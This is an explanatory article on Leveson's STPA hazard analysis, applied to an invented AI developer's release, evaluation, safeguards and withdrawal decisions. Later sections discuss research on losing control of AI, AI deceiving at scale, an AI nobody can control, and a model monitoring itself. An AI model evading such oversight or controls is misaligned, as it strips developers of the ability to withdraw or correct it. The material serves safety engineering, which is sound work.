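# System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for AI systems and their developers

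## The accident model behind STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, used to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derived it from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), her theory of why accidents happen. STAMP treats an accident as the result of inadequate control, meaning that some limit on the system's behaviour was missing or was not enforced. Broken parts can cause this, but where software runs the system, the cause that matters is often something else. According to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), engineers in aviation, defence and the car industry now use STPA widely.

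STPA treats software, human operators and whole organisations as parts of the system, so an analyst can apply it to an AI model and to the company that trains and releases it. A model can do harm even when every component works correctly, and people decide whether to release it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) holds that STPA finds causes of accidents that older methods miss. The older methods start from a different model of how accidents happen.

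### Accidents as chains of events

The older model treats an accident as a chain of events, like a row of falling dominoes, in which each event causes the next and the last is the loss. Leveson and Thomas illustrate it with a pressure tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way at operating pressure, and fragments injure people or wreck equipment. Preventing the accident means breaking the chain somewhere, with stronger metal, a barrier, a back-up part or a checklist for the operator.

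Several standard methods grew out of this picture. Fault tree analysis starts from the unwanted event and works backward, using AND and OR logic, to the combinations of lower-level events that would cause it. Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) works forward from the ways each component can fail to the effects of each failure. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), common in the chemical industry, a team looks for ways a plant could deviate from its intended operation, such as no flow in a pipe that should carry some.

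Leveson developed a competing method, but her objections to these methods do not depend on accepting it. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she points out that an investigator can always add an earlier event to the chain, so the "root cause" is just the event at which somebody stopped looking, often because they had found a person to blame. Investigators also choose how to explain the links between events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach and then typed R, the code for a different beacon near Bogotá, into the flight computer, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes the request or the entry, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how one led to the other, including a hurried crew, a chart whose labels did not match the computer's, gaps in the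 airline's training and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully accounts for the sequence and suggests a different remedy.

She also objects to studying parts one at a time. Combining separate analyses describes the whole accurately only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system, the parts interact in simple and known ways, and no feedback loops run between them. Assigning probabilities also requires failures to be random. Leveson and Thomas grant that these assumptions held well enough for older electromechanical machinery. But software does not wear out, and when it contributes to an accident, it has usually done exactly what its designers intended.

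In one of the handbook's examples, car ferries in Washington State came to a standstill one day because rental cars could not be driven off them, although no component of any car had failed. A local rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, and the ferries' motion triggered the device.

### Safety as a control problem

STAMP starts from the idea in systems theory that some properties are emergent, meaning that they arise from how parts interact and cannot be found by inspecting any single part. Leveson's 2004 paper gives the example of a valve. An engineer can establish the valve's reliability, which is the probability that it will do what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. But the engineer cannot tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in. A reliable part can be dangerous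 in the wrong place, and making it more reliable may then increase the danger.

If safety arises from interactions, something has to keep those interactions within limits. Leveson calls these limits safety constraints and makes them, rather than events, the basic unit of the theory. An accident happens when a component failure, an outside disturbance or an interaction among working components breaks a constraint and the system's controls do not handle the problem. The constraint may never have been set, it may not have reached the people who had to keep it, or they may have enforced it badly.

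A chain-of-events explanation of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* would start with a rubber ring that failed to seal a tiny gap in a booster joint against hot gas. Leveson instead treats the ring as a control that did not enforce its constraint, and asks why the designers chose it, why nobody caught the flaw in development, why data on eroded rings from earlier flights did not lead to changes, and why managers approved the launch.

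STAMP therefore still covers component failure, and Leveson and Thomas describe the chain of failures as a special case of it. Because STAMP excludes no kind of cause, it can accommodate any accident, so no accident can count as evidence against it. Its value has to be judged by the methods people build on it. The handbook describes STAMP as a set of assumptions, not a method of analysis.

Leveson's 2026 article extends the idea to risk. Engineers usually express risk in terms of a failure's probability and severity, but Leveson defines it by the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints. Her approach gives an analyst a list of weak or missing controls instead of a single number. This is useful for a new kind of system with no failure record, but it makes it harder to show that a risk falls below a numerical limit.

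### Once round a control loop

STAMP describes control as a loop with five elements. A controller issues control actions, which change a process, and feedback brings information about the process back to the controller. The controller keeps a process model, which is its current picture of the state of the process. This model is a set of beliefs in a person and a set of stored variables in a program. The controller chooses its next action based only on this model.

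A case from a chemical plant in England, which the safety engineer Trevor Kletz described in 1982 and Leveson retells in her 2004 paper, illustrates every part of the control loop. The controller was a computer, and the process was the reaction. The computer's control actions set the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat. Sensors around the plant supplied feedback, including warnings of faults. The programmers had been told that when a fault occurred, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm.

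On the day of the accident, the computer had added catalyst and just begun to increase the flow of cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. As its specification required, the program sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the reactor's contents escaped into the atmosphere.

In Leveson's account, no component failed. The relief valve opened as it should, and the software met its requirements. A second computer running the same program, or a better valve, would not have prevented the accident. The fault was in the rule, which was safe only if the plant could stay in its current state, and for a few moments after the catalyst went in, it could not. The computer needed a process model that tracked whether the reaction had begun and whether the cooling had caught up, and a rule that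 used that information.

The missing constraint, according to Leveson, is that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow into the reactor, so the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. By her own account, some water was already flowing when the alarm came, so the constraint would certainly have prevented the accident only if it also specified how much water must flow.

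Loops can break at other points too. Leveson cites accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators sent a command to a valve and the panel indicated that the valve had moved. The designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had reached the valve. This incorrect feedback made the operators' process model wrong, and they made decisions that would have been sensible if the plant had been in the state they believed it was in.

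After the reactor accident, an engineer could correctly draw it as a fault tree, with "catalyst added", "cooling low" and "controls frozen" joined by an AND. The two schools disagree about whether a search for failures would have identified these three conditions in advance, given that none of them is a failure.

### The terms of an analysis

Leveson and Thomas build STPA on five terms, which the table applies to the reactor. The constraint is Leveson's, and the other entries apply the handbook's definitions to her account of the accident.

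| Term | Meaning | In the reactor case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that the people with a stake in the system will not accept | Chemicals injure people or pollute the surroundings |
| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions | The reactor releases its contents into the air |
| Safety constraint | A condition the system must keep to so that a hazard does not arise | Cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to enter the reactor |
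| Unsafe control action | A control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context, because the controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or keeps it up for the wrong time | The computer does not raise the cooling flow after it has added catalyst |
| Loss scenario | An account of the causes that could produce an unsafe control action or stop a safe one from working | A minor fault signal arrives before the cooling has caught up, and the rule for faults freezes the water at a low rate |

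STPA distinguishes hazards, which designers can control, from losses, which also depend on conditions they can't control. If a chemical plant releases a toxic cloud and the wind carries it away from people, the release is still a hazard, because it would kill people if the wind blew toward them. The plant's engineers can act to prevent the release, but they can't control the wind. A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to enter. "Aircraft in flight" doesn't qualify, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because aircraft are built to fly. "Aircraft too close to another aircraft" does qualify.

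Leveson and Thomas count death and injury as losses, along with environmental damage, mission failure, lost reputation and leaked information. They leave it to the system's stakeholders to decide which losses an analysis should address. This choice comes first and shapes the rest of the analysis, because every hazard must trace back to a loss on the list. If stakeholders leave out a loss, the analysis won't identify the hazards that lead only to it.

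Whether a control action is unsafe also depends on context. A command to brake is right when an aircraft has just landed but may be disastrous during take-off. Designers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context. The analyst must therefore specify when an action is unsafe, based on the actual state of the world rather than what the controller believes it to be. A mistaken belief belongs in the loss scenario, as one possible reason for the action.

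STPA has four steps: defining the losses and hazards, mapping the control loops, identifying the unsafe control actions, and describing the scenarios that could cause them.

### What counts as control

STAMP uses "control" more broadly than ordinary English does, to mean any constraint on behaviour, whether people, rules or software impose it. Leveson and Thomas count mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures, government regulations, insurance contracts, the courts, a firm's culture and self-interest as control. A manager who sets priorities and a regulator who grants a licence are both controllers.

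Control does not imply obedience either. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, yet a pilot may disregard an instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft. An arrow drawn from one party to another means only that a channel for commands exists. The analyst must still examine whether the command arrives and whether anyone acts on it.

Control loops form a hierarchy, called the control structure, because the controller in one loop may be the controlled process in the loop above. Leveson's general version from 2004 has legislatures at the top, then regulators, courts, insurers and industry bodies, then company management, and so on down to the operator and the machine. Each level imposes constraints on the level below and receives reports from it. She draws separate hierarchies for developing and operating a system because a manufacturer may control only development, while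 safety depends on both. The upper loops are slow, and standards can take years to write, so when technology changes quickly the lower levels have to make up for outdated rules.

Leveson's 2026 article re-examines a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, in which problems at several levels combined. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with a liquid, ethylbenzene. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but nobody repeated the test after the catalyst's composition changed. The two reacted and gas built up. An automatic system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, the outlet for waste gas, which also trapped the gas. Every protection device worked as designed until the vessel burst.

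The operators had added heat when there was already too much. They thought the start-up was going too slowly, and no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising. Management had let operators without the necessary experience write the start-up instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed the result. Dutch inspectors checked that the company had the right procedures on paper and made a few spot checks of their use. People at every level, from the designers and hazard analysts to the operators, wrongly believed that the catalyst was harmless. Leveson worked from the Dutch Safety Board's report and did not question the people involved, and she says that some of the reasons for management's decisions are surmise. She shows more firmly that the same few terms can describe a program, an operator and a company.

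### From the 2004 paper to "Safety-III"

Leveson had published a book on computers and safety in 1995. The 2004 paper, in *Safety Science*, named the theory and classified the ways a control loop can go wrong. It presented both as a basis for new kinds of hazard analysis and accident investigation. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), an outside reader's summary, highlights her convictions that safety is a characteristic of systems and that investigators should look for the social and organisational side of an accident as well as the technical one.

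*Engineering a Safer World* (2012) was the book-length treatment of STAMP. It first argues against explaining accidents through event chains, hindsight and blame, then introduces systems theory, and then sets out STAMP, beginning with safety constraints. Leveson and Thomas wrote the 2018 handbook for people starting on a real project. They left out most of the theory and explained the four steps using aircraft brakes as a running example, with further chapters on organisations and early signs of rising risk. By then STAMP had two main tools, STPA for use before an accident and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for use after one.

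"Safety-III" is a later, polemical label for the same approach. It responds to the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who contrasted an old "Safety-I", which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, with his own "Safety-II", which aims for as many as possible to go right. Leveson's 2020 report, *Safety III*, compares STAMP with Hollnagel's model and others. Her 2026 paper, *Safety-III*, turns to health care. In it, she argues that nobody ever practised Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it, since engineers have always tried to prevent accidents and not merely react to them. She also finds "going right" too vague to use, because a plant can meet its production quota while polluting a river.

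Her reply is not always fair to him. At one point she takes "going right" to mean that no adverse event occurs, and shows that his claims then become truisms. But a passage she quotes elsewhere suggests that he means the study of everyday successful work instead. In her view, safety is freedom from the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, accidents come from inadequate control over hazards, and there is no such thing as a root cause.

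She supports the last point with a case from a hospital. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and the omission had never mattered. But this operation was new to the hospital and required the drug. Nobody had told the nurse, the handover between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and the electronic record did not show whose job it was. Everyone thought someone else was giving the drug. This happened three times before investigators examined the problem this way. A chain-of-events analysis would have stopped at the nurse, and disciplining the nurse would have left all these gaps in place.

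Leveson's April 2026 article, the more cautious of her two statements that year, addresses the chemical industry, where HAZOP is still the usual method. She writes that very few scientific comparisons of STPA and HAZOP exist and that the published ones have weaknesses. She accepts that the industry may choose something other than STAMP, so long as it updates tools that are 50 to 70 years old. She considers this urgent partly because operators' work has changed. They used to run the process by following steps, but now they mostly monitor the automation that runs it, and they make mistakes when they lose track of the system's state. She expects AI in process control to make this worse.

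## Setting the boundary, the losses and the control structure

Analysts begin an STPA by deciding what to protect and how much of the world to examine, and only then consider what could go wrong. Suppose a company develops a general-purpose AI model that the public can use for open-ended tasks such as writing, programming and answering questions. It releases a new version every 7 days, with safeguards including filters that screen requests and answers, rules on who may use which functions, and staff who watch for misuse. A new version may be able to help someone do serious harm, for instance by explaining how to make a poison, even if the previous one could not.

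### Where to draw the boundary

Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction created by the analyst, so no boundary is inherently correct. They advise analysts to include the parts that the designers have some control over. An AI developer could reasonably draw the boundary around the model, the product built around it, the company, or the company and its regulators.

With a boundary around the model, the analyst can study which requests produce which answers and how training changed them. This analysis can catch a new version that gives working instructions for a poison when the old one did not. But whether anybody comes to harm depends on who can use the model and which filters are applied to it, and both lie outside the boundary. People can also directly control little inside it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted STPA for AI under the name PHASE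 (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Its three cases were an early warning of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use to sketch scenes for videos. The people involved in these systems could choose data, architectures and metrics, but they reported limited insight into, and control over, what a model had learned internally. The paper therefore drew its boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model.

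A boundary around the product includes the filters, user accounts, interface and monitoring, so the analyst can now see mismatches between parts. For example, engineers may have tuned a filter to last month's version of the model, and it may miss explanations that only this week's version can give, although neither the filter nor the model is broken. The analyst still cannot see why nobody retuned the filter.

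Widening the boundary to include the company lets the analysis cover the people who could have retuned the model or the filter, what they knew, and what other work they had at the time. In the image-generator case, Rismani and colleagues describe how model developers might receive incomplete safety requirements, or too little time to meet them before a deadline. Testing the model or the filter would not reveal either problem.

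If the analyst includes regulators too, the control structure shows where some of the company's own constraints come from. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to classify the ways people could lose control of AI systems. They note that regulators may have written no rule because the technology moved faster than they did, or may have written one too vague for a company to turn into limits on its operations.

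A company cannot redesign its regulator, so the handbook's rule about control would leave the regulator outside the system boundary. Yet in the chapter on safety management, Leveson and Thomas say that a company in a regulated industry needs to include government agencies in its control structure, and perhaps courts, insurers and user groups as well. The company can follow both pieces of advice by drawing the regulator as a controller above itself and using the analysis to look for changes the company can make, such as sending the regulator better reports. A ministry carrying out the same analysis would put itself inside the boundary.

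A wide boundary can also be too vague to use. For the image generators, Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the platform" covered so many activities that they could not tell whether anyone could control a given hazard within it. They narrowed the boundary to making and publishing one particular output, where the artist's prompt, the filters and the decision to publish are all points of control. They drew three boundaries for each system, joined by the control actions and feedback that cross them, but they stress that three is not a rule. One analyst did most of this work, and for the sepsis system she relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper, so the cases don't show whether another analyst would draw the same boundaries.

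The invented developer's analyst draws the boundary around the company. Inside it are the safeguards, the model versions in public use and the people who decide on releases. Users are outside it, like the wind around a chemical plant, because the company can close an account but cannot control what people want to do with the model. The worst-case outside conditions that the analyst assumes therefore include a user who has an account and intends to hurt people.

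### Losses

In Leveson and Thomas's method, the analyst lists everyone with a stake in the system, asks what each values, and turns each value into a loss. Owners of a power station value generating electricity, so "loss of electrical power generation" goes on the list of losses alongside deaths and contamination. A loss must not name a component or a cause, because an entry such as "deaths due to filter failure" would commit the analysis to one explanation before it began.

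The list of losses tends to be longer for AI systems. Rismani and colleagues found three kinds in their cases: traditional safety-critical losses, performance losses (including money and reputation), and what they call sociotechnical losses, meaning harms to people or groups that fit neither of the other kinds. For the insulin pump, they listed the patient's death or injury, lost comfort and autonomy, lost efficiency and lost money. The list for the image generators includes lost creativity and lost diversity but no deaths. Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing on existing catalogues of algorithmic harm, industry regulations and the affected communities, since people dispute which of these harms count.

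It's not always obvious whether an item is a loss or a hazard. Barrett and colleagues report two views of losing control over an AI. The more common view treats it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm, which would make it a hazard in STPA. The other treats it as a psychological harm in itself, worth preventing whatever follows, which would make it a loss. The choice matters because a hazard stays on the list only if it can lead to some loss, while a loss needs no further justification.

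The invented developer's list has one entry:

**L-1:** People die or suffer injuries with the model's help.

A strict reader of the handbook might object to the last four words because they mention a part of the system. They exclude deaths unrelated to the developer. Dropping them would change little, because every hazard must describe a state of the developer's own system anyway.

Leveson and Thomas also ask analysts to write down which losses they have excluded. Here the analyst has left out privacy, fraud, the company's reputation and its income. This keeps the example manageable, but with L-1 as the only loss, nothing in the analysis can count against holding a version back, since a version that nobody can use injures nobody. By contrast, the handbook's list for a nuclear power station includes "reactor shut down" as a hazard, because a shut-down reactor generates no electricity. If the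 developer added "customers lose the service" as a second loss, it would have to treat having no version available as a hazard, which withdrawing a version could cause. Stakeholders can rank their losses, so the developer could still put injuries first.

### Hazards, written well and badly

A hazard in the handbook's format has three parts: the system, the condition to prevent, and the losses to which it leads. The developer's hazard is:

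**H-1:** A version is in public use whose capabilities exceed what the developer set its safeguards for [L-1].

H-1 describes a state of the whole system and gives no cause for it. In the worst case, where someone with an account wants to hurt people, the state leads to L-1. The developer can always avoid this state by holding the version back or strengthening the safeguards. H-1 concerns what the version can actually do, which may be more than the developer's tests have shown. A version that can explain how to make a poison puts the developer in the hazardous state from its first day in use, even if nobody finds out for a month.

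An analyst used to other methods might instead write the hazard as "The safety filter fails to block unsafe requests." This wording names one component and assumes it has failed. It also uses the word "unsafe", which the hazard is supposed to define. An analyst who starts from this sentence will look for reasons the filter might break, and is likely to overlook the case where the filter meets its specification but the specification fits an older version of the system.

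Other candidates are unsuitable for different reasons. "A person with violent intentions opens an account" describes the outside world, while "a highly capable model is in public use" describes the company's normal business, as "aircraft in flight" would for an airline.

Analysts can also too easily define a hazard in terms of the system's own specification. For the sepsis system, Rismani and colleagues list the hazard that developers produce a model or output that falls short of performance requirements. But a model could meet every requirement and still harm babies if the requirements were wrong. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that the specified functions are safe and correct. A hazard closer to their rules would describe a condition on the ward, such as an infected baby going untreated.

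They suggest keeping the list to seven to ten hazards at most and grouping entries if it grows longer. For a large system, analysts can then split a hazard by asking what must be controlled to prevent it. For an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground, the answers are deceleration, acceleration and steering, and each yields more specific hazards, such as too little deceleration after landing. Splitting H-1 this way gives three conditions: a version enters public use with capabilities already above its safeguards, its safeguards weaken during use, or its capabilities grow during use, for example when customers connect it to new tools. The third is easy to overlook if the analyst thinks of safety as a decision made on release day.

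### From hazards to constraints

To get a safety constraint, the analyst inverts the hazard:

**SC-1:** The capabilities of every version in public use must stay within what the developer set its safeguards for [H-1].

The handbook also has a form for what must happen if prevention fails:

**SC-2:** If a version in public use exceeds its safeguards, the developer must detect this and act to prevent or limit injuries [H-1].

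In the handbook's aviation example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance from each other. If they come closer, this must be detected and a collision prevented. Leveson and Thomas don't specify how, because naming a collision-avoidance device at this stage could lead designers to overlook a better solution.

Constraints on the developer should likewise not prescribe a method. "Test every version for two weeks before release" (an illustrative period) is one possible way to satisfy SC-1, not a constraint itself. A company could also give every version safeguards strict enough for the most capable model it expects to build, or remove a dangerous capability in training. An analysis that began with the two-week test would focus on whether people follow the procedure, and would be less likely to find cases where they followed it and the version was still too capable.

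The constraints are mechanical inversions of the hazards, so they can be no better than the hazards. SC-1 has the same difficulty as H-1, because somebody must be able to compare a version's capabilities with a level of safeguards. If the company cannot make that comparison, writing the constraint will expose the problem but not solve it.

### Building the control structure

In step two the analyst maps who or what enforces the constraints. Leveson and Thomas begin with a rough drawing and add detail in rounds. Two or three pilots appear as one "flight crew", and a command such as "climb" stands for all the buttons and levers involved. A remote pilot's instruction may pass through a console, a network, a transmitter and a satellite before it reaches a drone, but the first drawing shows only that the pilot can send it. That drawing needs at least one controller, one control action and one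 controlled process.

The analyst then derives responsibilities from the constraints, and control actions from the responsibilities. The next step is to work out what information each controller needs and what feedback could supply it. The handbook's example is an aircraft's brake control unit, a computer that can apply the brakes automatically. One of its responsibilities is to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs information about whether the aircraft is skidding, which wheel-speed sensors can supply. The flight crew must switch the unit off if it malfunctions, so they need a signal that it has. An analyst who started from the existing sensors would have no particular reason to notice that this signal was missing.

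For the developer, four groups share the work. An evaluation team must find out what each version can do. A safeguards team must match the safeguards to that. A release board, which is a committee of managers, must let a version out only when both have happened. These three responsibilities trace to SC-1, and the first one also serves SC-2, because the evaluation team can test a version again after its release. An operations team, which runs the service day to day, must notice trouble and stop it, which traces to SC-2. Between them they have five control actions:

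| Controller | Control action | What it acts on | What the controller needs to know | Feedback that returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release board | Approve a release | The operations team, which then puts the version into public use | What the version can do and what its safeguards cover | Evaluation report; current safeguard level |
| Evaluation team | Order an evaluation | The staff and programs that test a version | What has changed since the last tested version, and what the new one can do | Test results; notes from the training staff on what they changed |
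| Safeguards team | Set the safeguard level | The filters and access rules around the deployed model | What the version can do and how often the filters let harmful requests through | Evaluation report; results of filter tests |
| Operations team | Withdraw a version | The deployed model | Whether the version in use exceeds its safeguards | Misuse reports; test results that arrive after release |
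| Operations team | Suspend an account | One user's access to the deployed model | Whether the user is seeking help to hurt people | Flagged conversations; complaints from outside |

The control structure diagram has the release board at the top, the operations team below it and the deployed model at the bottom. Arrows for control actions point down and arrows for feedback point up. The evaluation and safeguards teams are to one side, each with its own loop. The arrow between them for the evaluation report is horizontal because neither team commands the other.

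Leveson and Thomas advise against labelling arrows in the control structure "command" or "status". A label should name the kind of information sent, not the medium, so the release board receives an "evaluation report" rather than "an email". If the arrow from the evaluation team to the board were labelled "status", a reader couldn't tell whether the board learns what the version can do or only that testing has finished.

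### Deciding who controls whom

In a company, it can be hard to decide which way an arrow in the control structure should point. An alarming test result may cause the release board to stop a release, but the evaluation report is still feedback, and the evaluation team does not control the board. Leveson and Thomas say that being able to trigger a response is not enough to make someone a controller. A pilot who declares an emergency forces air traffic control to respond, but has no authority over air traffic control and does not manage the airspace. A controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal, usually one broader than the goals of whatever it controls, and supervises the result.

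The control structure would be different if company rules let the evaluation team forbid a release. The handbook describes such an arrangement in SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme for submarines. An independent technical authority decides which options are acceptable, and programme managers may choose only among those. A separate organisation, equal in rank to both, checks compliance. If the invented developer copied this, the evaluators would tell the board which combinations of version and safeguard level it could choose from. The table would then need another row, with the evaluation team as controller and the board as the party it controls.

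According to Leveson and Thomas, analysts can mislabel some of these arrows without much damage. If they label a control action as feedback, they will not examine it in step three, but in step four they consider what happens when feedback is late or missing and should reach the same scenario. This reassurance does not cover arrows that analysts leave out.

A control structure is more likely to have omissions when it describes a company than when it describes a machine, because a company has no blueprint and its organisation chart may not match what people do. Leveson and Thomas recommend interviewing managers, engineers and if possible customers, with a promise of anonymity, before building the model. Insiders then check the draft, which may take several rounds because each reviewer may know only part of the structure. Rismani and colleagues gathered information in whatever way each project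 allowed. For the insulin pump, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

### Gaps that show in the drawing

Leveson and Thomas observe that some flaws become obvious as soon as the control structure is drawn. For example, a controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose safely, or information may go to people who can't use it. The developer's table has several such flaws, which an analyst can find by reading across the rows before starting step three.

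Misuse reports go to the operations team, which can withdraw a version or suspend an account but cannot tighten the filters. The safeguards team can, but it doesn't receive the reports, so it learns that users have found a way around a filter only when somebody happens to tell it. Adding a feedback path from operations to safeguards would fix this.

The release board approves a new version every 7 days but gets no regular report on how the last one behaved. The operations team can withdraw a version without asking the board, which is sensible for the same reason that pilots can bypass the automatic system and brake by hand in an emergency. But the board could then approve the next version without knowing that the last one had problems.

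The board must hold a release until the evaluation team and the safeguards team have both finished their work, but nobody is responsible for coordinating them. The safeguards team needs the evaluation report before it can set the right level, and in a 7-day cycle a late report leaves it little time. Each team might assume that somebody else is keeping track. In the handbook's example of an engineering company, four managers of equal rank share the coordination of projects, and Leveson and Thomas point out that no individual is responsible for it. They also criticize companies that declare everyone responsible for safety, because nobody is then responsible for it.

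The table also omits the 7-day schedule. STAMP counts setting priorities as control, so whoever set the schedule, presumably the chief executive or the directors, is a controller missing from the drawing. Leaving them out is acceptable at this level of detail, but the next round should add them and the feedback they receive. The drawing would then show, for example, if they hear about missed release dates every week but about misuse once a year.

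Independence is harder to see in a table. Leveson and Thomas suggest that someone other than the project's manager should decide whether a project has passed a milestone. Whether the release board meets this standard depends on its members. If they are also responsible for the release dates, their responsibilities conflict, and the drawing should show both.

The table is worth carrying forward with its gaps unrepaired, because it describes how the invented company works today. The company needs to know what those gaps could lead to before it decides which to fix first.

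### The AI model as controlled process, controller or both

In the developer's control structure, the model is at the bottom, controlled by everyone else. AI can also be higher up. Barrett and colleagues point out that it may be the controlled process or the controller, and that control structures for systems with AI take several shapes. People may control an AI directly, control a larger process that contains one, work through an automated controller that contains AI, or rely on AI to help with their own decisions.

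The three cases in Rismani and colleagues cover most of this range. The image models and their filters were controlled processes, which developers and users acted on. The insulin pump's algorithm was a controller because it set the dose without a person's approval. The sepsis system predicts which babies are likely to develop an infection, and a clinician makes the final decision, so formally it only gives advice. But if the hospital required doctors to act on every alert, the system would constrain their decisions, and Rismani and colleagues would draw it as a controller.

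Treating the algorithm as a controller doesn't fit the handbook's test well. An alert that sets off a response resembles the pilot's emergency call, which is feedback. The hospital's management has the purposes and authority here, and it exercises them by making the rule. On this reading, the structure needs an arrow from management to the doctors, and the alert stays feedback. The advantage of drawing the algorithm as a controller is that the analyst will examine each alert in step three as an action that could be wrong, late or missing. Drawing the arrow from management instead leads the analyst to examine the rule itself and the managers who could change it. An analyst worried about the sepsis system would benefit from drawing both arrows.

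A single model can be a controller and a controlled process at the same time. Suppose a customer of the invented developer sets up the model as an agent, a program that carries out a task by operating other software, and has it run the equipment in a chemistry laboratory. The model now controls the equipment, receiving readings from the instruments and sending commands to pumps and heaters. It is still a controlled process itself, because the developer can withdraw the version and the customer can change its instructions. The developer's table leaves out the loop between the model and the equipment because the laboratory is outside the boundary. If it sells the model for such uses, the developer's analyst has to decide whether to move the boundary.

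AI may also enter the upper loops. The evaluation team might use a model to score test answers, and the operations team might use one to flag conversations. The flagging model would then be part of the feedback channel through which people learn about the deployed model. If the company used the deployed model to do the flagging, the diagram would show one component providing feedback on itself, which is a good reason to label these channels with the source of the information as well as its content.

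It is an open question whether this control structure still works for much more capable systems. Barrett and colleagues note that STPA already deals with weaker controllers of stronger things, such as a chief executive who controls an organisation of thousands of people. They also list ways in which AI may differ from people, including its speed and the scale on which it could deceive. Their detailed analysis covers one human controller and one process containing an AI. They draw managers, executives and regulators above that loop, but do not analyse those layers or systems of several interacting AIs.

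They also consider an AI that nobody can control, for which no effective control structure could exist. They think drawing a control structure might still help, because it could show designers that they should not build the system. But an arrow marked "withdraw a version" looks the same whether or not the withdrawal would work, so the drawing can't show whether the AI is controllable until the analyst examines how each command could fail.

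## Finding unsafe control actions and their causes

In step three of an STPA, the analyst works out when each control action could lead to a hazard. In step four, the analyst works out why that would happen. The invented developer has five control actions, from approving a release to suspending an account, and the same four questions apply to each.

### Four ways an action can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas consider four ways a control action could lead to a hazard. The controller may not give it, may give it when it is unsafe to do so, may give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or may continue it too long or stop it too soon. For example, an aircraft's automatic brake unit may not brake after landing, may brake during take-off, may start braking too long after touchdown, or may stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

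They call these categories provably complete because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. If the command has a setting, such as how hard to brake, the setting can be too low, too high or in the wrong direction, and all of these belong under the second question. An analyst using the categories can still miss unsafe control actions by overlooking a context in which giving the command would be dangerous.

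In the handbook's format, an unsafe control action (UCA) has five parts: the controller, the type of unsafe action, the control action itself, the context, and a link to a hazard. One of the developer's UCAs is "The release board approves a release when the new version's capabilities exceed what the developer set its safeguards for [H-1]." A common mistake is to put the result where the context should be, as in "The release board approves a release, resulting in injuries." Designers can't use that version because it doesn't identify which approvals to prevent.

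Leveson and Thomas keep an unsafe control action on the list even if engineers object that a safeguard would catch it. For example, they keep the automatic unit's failure to brake, although pilots can brake by hand, because the back-up might not work and nobody would deliberately design the unit to do nothing. For the same reason, the developer's analyst keeps the approval of a too-capable version on the list, even though the operations team could withdraw it afterwards. This makes the list longer without separating likely entries from unlikely ones. Leveson and Thomas would rank entries by the losses they lead to, but that doesn't help a developer that has listed only one loss.

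### The twenty cells

Five actions and four ways make 20 cells. The table gives the eight cells for two of the actions in full.

| | Approve a release | Withdraw a version |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | **UCA-1:** The release board does not approve a release when the version in public use exceeds its safeguards and the new version would correct this [H-1] | **UCA-4:** The operations team does not withdraw a version when its capabilities exceed what the developer set its safeguards for [H-1] |
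| Given | **UCA-2:** The release board approves a release when the new version's capabilities exceed what the developer set its safeguards for [H-1] | **UCA-5:** The operations team withdraws a version when the older version that takes its place exceeds the safeguards now in force [H-1] |
| Wrong time or order | **UCA-3:** The release board approves a release before the safeguards team has put in place the level that the new version needs [H-1] | **UCA-6:** The operations team withdraws a version more than N hours after its capabilities have come to exceed its safeguards [H-1] |
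| Wrong duration | Empty | **UCA-7:** The operations team ends the withdrawal of a version before the safeguards cover what it can do [H-1] |

The N in UCA-6 is a number the developer has not yet chosen. The handbook's examples have similar gaps, marked "TBD", because analysts often know that a delay matters before they know how much delay is too much.

Withdrawing a version can be unsafe (UCA-5) because users then go back to an earlier version, and the safeguards team may have retuned the filters since that version was current. The earlier version would then run behind filters that fit a different model. UCA-5 is the least obvious entry because withdrawing a version looks safe in any circumstances.

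The second table covers the other three actions in shortened form.

| | Order an evaluation (evaluation team) | Set the safeguard level (safeguards team) | Suspend an account (operations team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | **UCA-8:** No evaluation when a version can do more than the last one tested | **UCA-11:** No new level when a new version can do more than the current level covers | **UCA-15:** No suspension when the user is seeking help to hurt people |
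| Given | **UCA-9:** An evaluation that leaves out a dangerous capability the version has | **UCA-12:** A level too low for the version in use | Empty |
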